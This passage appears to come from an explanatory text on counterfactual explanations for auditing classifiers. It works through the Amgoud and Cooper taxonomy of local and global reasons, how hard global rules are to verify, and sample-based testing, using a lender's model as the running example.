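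With images, the gap may be in the list of concepts. When Abid and colleagues removed "snow" from their list, they got "mountain" instead. People who describe the images freely can name concepts missing from the list, but only ones they notice. Counting the errors that no listed change corrects can help reveal such gaps. For the lender, the changes to employment and credit history leave only 6 of the 60 errors uncorrected. If they had left 40, the auditor's list would most likely have lacked something important. A small number of uncorrected errors is less informative, because a change may correct an error without being its cause.

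### Local and global counterfactuals

An auditor who wants certainty about the whole model needs a different kind of statement than a counterfactual search produces. Amgoud and Cooper classify the possible statements by what they guarantee. They start from nine properties one might want in a method, work out which are compatible, and arrive at five types of counterfactual. Each type consists of a set of feature values and concerns the class the model gave the original input.

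| Type | What it guarantees | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Every input that lacks any of these values gets another class | No |
| Global sufficient reason | Every input that has all these values gets another class | Yes |
| Sceptical necessary reason (local) | The original input gets another class if all these values change, whatever replaces them | No |
| Sceptical sufficient reason (local) | Every input that has all these values gets another class, and the original has none of them | No |
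| Credulous sufficient reason (local) | The original input gets another class if it takes on these values | Yes |

The weak explanations that nearly all existing methods produce belong to the last type. The sceptical sufficient reason has a guarantee that covers every input, but it still counts as local because the values have to be new to the particular input.

The toy classifier that suggests where to take a friend illustrates the two global types of reason. It suggests the beach on every hot day and on no other day, whatever the friend's favourite activity, so "hot" is a global necessary reason for the beach. The mountain and the cinema have no global necessary reason, because no weather or activity is common to all the cases in either class. "Reading" is a global sufficient reason against the mountain, because the classifier never sends someone who likes reading there.

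"Salaried" would be a global sufficient reason against rejection only if the lender's model approved every salaried applicant, but it wrongly rejected 15 of them in the auditor's data alone. "Self-employed" would be a global necessary reason for rejection only if everyone the model rejected were self-employed, and the same 15 applicants rule this out too. The finding that "salaried" corrects 70% of the errors is a claim about frequency, which no type in the classification covers.

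The auditor can still turn a local counterfactual into a global guarantee by adding conditions. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this is always possible if she adds enough of the applicant's other values. In the extreme case she adds all of them, and the guarantee covers only this one altered application. This is also why a global sufficient reason always exists. A guarantee with few conditions is much more useful. If the model approves every salaried applicant who earns over €40,000, for example, the auditor has learned a rule that covers many people.

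Such a rule is hard to check. To check a credulous sufficient reason, the auditor makes the change and runs the model once. To check either global type, she has to know that no possible input is an exception, and 30 yes-or-no features already allow about a billion inputs. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this check is co-NP-complete for classifiers written as logical formulas with yes-or-no features. A single exception refutes the rule, but no known method can quickly confirm every true rule. Some models, such as decision trees, allow much faster checks for certain questions.

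Their definitions assume that each feature has a finite number of values, so an auditor would first have to divide income and debts into ranges. Every combination of values also counts as an input, even an impossible one. A rule might therefore fail only because of an applicant who could not exist, and the auditor would have to decide in advance whether to exclude such cases.

If she can't check every input, she can test the rule on a random sample of real applications that meet its conditions. If the model approves all of 299 salaried applicants who earn over €40,000, she can be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 1% of such applicants. That may be good enough for the lender, but a single later rejection would show that the rule doesn't always hold.
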